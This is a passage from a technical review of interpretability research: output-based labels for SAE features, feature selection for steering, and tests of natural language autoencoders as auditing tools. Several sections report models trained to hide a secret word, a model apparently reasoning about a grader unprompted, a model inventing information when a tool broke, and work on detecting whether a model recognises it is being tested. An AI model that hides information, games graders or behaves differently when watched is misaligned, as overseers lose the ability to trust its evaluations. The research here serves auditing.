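Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked whether descriptions of SAE features improve when the labeller has information about outputs. They compared descriptions based on activating texts, the usual method, with two alternatives. One of these uses the table of weights with which a model converts its final activation into a score for every token. Applying the table to a feature's dictionary entry v gives

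w = U × norm(v)

where U is the table, norm is the model's usual rescaling step and w lists the scores. The labeller receives the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other alternative amplifies the feature on 32 random pieces of text and gives the labeller the tokens whose scores change the most.

The researchers evaluated descriptions of about 9,600 SAE features from three models, and 2,560 neurons from a fourth, in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, a language model used the description to pick which of three sets of text was written while the feature was amplified. The other two were written while random other features were amplified. The description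 passed if the language model picked correctly, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

Descriptions from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and those from output tokens did better on the output test, by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of information worked best overall. On the output test, which has only three choices, even the best descriptions identified the effects of only about 66% of features in the main stream of activations between layers, and 45% to 50% of features in the layers that feed into it.

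The two kinds of description often agree. In a manual comparison of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different but compatible aspects of the feature, and for another 23, the output-based description was more general. For the remaining 13, the descriptions had no clear connection. Since this sample excluded descriptions that had failed either test, disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

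Output-based descriptions can also help name features that never seem to be active, which can't be named by pointing at examples because there are none. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that a public collection listed as inactive and used their output tokens to construct new inputs. These inputs activated 62% of the features in the main stream but only 9% of the others. In most successes, the input was a single token after the marker that begins a text. But the method can describe only effects that tokens express, and a feature that tracks a word's position in a sentence may have no characteristic tokens.

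### Choosing features for steering

The difference between inputs and effects matters most to someone who wants to control a model. Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores, both using its 20 highest-scoring output tokens. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature which also appear on that list. The output score measures how strongly amplifying the feature promotes a token from the list after the neutral words "In my experience,". It is approximately

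(1 − r / V) × p

where p is the probability of the list's top-ranked token after the change, r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Few of the features sampled from two Gemma 2 models had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. A feature for "hair" from a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

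The researchers then tested whether the output score could improve results on AxBench, a set of steering tasks where SAEs had done badly. A language model judged whether the text included the intended concept, read fluently and followed the instructions. The table gives the combined score for Gemma-2-9B at two layers.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
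| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a light form of further training | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of the gain comes from repeating the experiment. Compared with their own unfiltered results, selecting features raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. AxBench also pairs each concept with a particular feature, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average. The filtered results may therefore cover easier concepts than the prompting results, and prompting still scored about twice as high. The experiment does show that a label based on inputs is a poor way to choose a feature for steering.

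Two later studies look for better ways to choose features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features that correlate best with a behaviour are not always the most effective for steering towards it, and suggests also considering features that split the same concept between them. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) uses only the arrangement of a dictionary's entries. It finds that how closely an entry's neighbours surround it partly predicts how much steering the feature needs, though less well in deep layers.

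### Tests with planted answers

In most intervention tests, researchers do not know in advance what a feature represents, so they cannot tell how often a labelling method misses something. They can find out by planting a fact or behaviour in a model and checking whether the method reveals it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They note that Anthropic already uses NLAs to audit models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, NLA descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

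The main planted test used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each trained to keep a different word secret. The NLA described the activation at the start of the model's reply, and another language model used the description to make three guesses at the word. In a second test, the researchers added a vector for a known concept to the activations at layer 12 and checked whether the NLA's description mentioned that concept.

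In other tests, the researchers knew the answers but had not planted them. Qwen tried to determine a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its activations than with the original text. This suggests that activations contain information the model can't readily report. But the NLA's initial training used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may also have learned to draw inferences that Qwen would not.

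A harder test was whether the NLA's description could distinguish mistakes caused by a misleading mark from other mistakes. Qwen read 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen chose the marked answer, the researchers removed the mark and asked again. The mark had misled Qwen if it now answered correctly, but not if it repeated the mistake. Unlike most claims that researchers have checked in NLA descriptions, this one concerns what the model would have done without the mark, so they could not check it by reading the text.

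The NLA normally reads layer 24, but in the planted tests, the same NLA did better on six of the secret words when given activations from earlier layers. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained a version that receives 28 layers at once, and it recovered these words more often.

Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones throughout training reduced the number of false claims, but mainly by making the descriptions vague. Doing this only for a short period at the end made the claims considerably more accurate with little increase in vagueness, although the NLA became worse at detecting injected concepts.

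### When longer training hurts

Bazzani and Mossing repeated the tests during training, with three random seeds for each of four designs. Every score improved greatly in the first 100 steps, but the scores then diverged, as the table shows.

| What the description should reveal | Change between steps 100 and 500 |
|---|---|
| A secret word | Improved for most of the period |
| An injected concept | Improved for most of the period |
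| A blogger's age group | Little change |
| Whether a hint caused a mistake | Little change |
| The period in which a book was written | Declined |
| A plausible method for solving a mathematics problem | Declined |

The reconstruction reward rose throughout training, so using it to decide when to stop would have produced an NLA that was worse at some auditing tasks. The researchers suggest that information about a book's period may help an auditor more than it helps rebuild the activation, so training replaces it with details more useful for reconstruction. An NLA can also improve reconstruction by quoting the source text without explaining anything. An NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens copied runs averaging 11.2 tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

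Some scores may have stayed level for a different reason. If an activation contains little information about what the model would do without a hint, training cannot add that information to the description. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Success on planted answers may not carry over to a real audit. A model trained specifically to hide one word may represent it more strongly than it would an ordinary intention, and the researchers knew where to look. Descriptions mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the reply than elsewhere, and averaging activations over longer stretches of text made it harder to find. In a test where Qwen invented information because a tool was broken, signs of invention were present throughout the false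 passage, so averaging helped until the stretch became longer than the passage. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't choose the best length of text to average over in advance.

### Several descriptions for one change

A successful intervention may not identify the right description of a feature, because different descriptions can predict the same change. For example, the edit that changed a planned "rabbit" to "mouse" showed that an activation influenced a rhyme, but not everything the activation represented. In the Dallas experiment, the "Texas" and "California" features could represent the states or only the names of their capitals. Both descriptions predict the answer "Sacramento", but a question about the state's largest city would distinguish them.

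| What the replaced features represent | Predicted answer for the capital | Predicted answer for the largest city |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Sacramento | Los Angeles |
| The name of the state's capital | Sacramento | Houston |

The texts that activate the features also help in choosing between descriptions. If the "Texas" features activate on passages about Texan ranches and oil fields that don't mention Austin, the broader description is more likely to be right. Input-based and output-based evidence can therefore be used to correct each other, even when neither is enough alone.

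It is harder to find a test that separates rival explanations when the claim is about what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to study whether Claude recognises when someone is testing it. They compared transcripts of tests with transcripts of ordinary use, steered the model towards and away from awareness of being tested, and edited prompts to make them more realistic. The NLA's measure of awareness changed as they expected each time. Šekrst and Geld object that the measure would also have changed if the activation represented only how artificial the prompt looked, or whether it was formatted like a benchmark.

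Researchers could separate these descriptions by using prompts whose appearance conflicts with the evidence about their origin. They could give the model a clumsy, artificial-looking request with convincing evidence that it came from a real user, and a natural-looking request with equally convincing evidence that it was a test. A representation of being tested should be stronger for the natural-looking request, and a representation of artificial style for the clumsy one.
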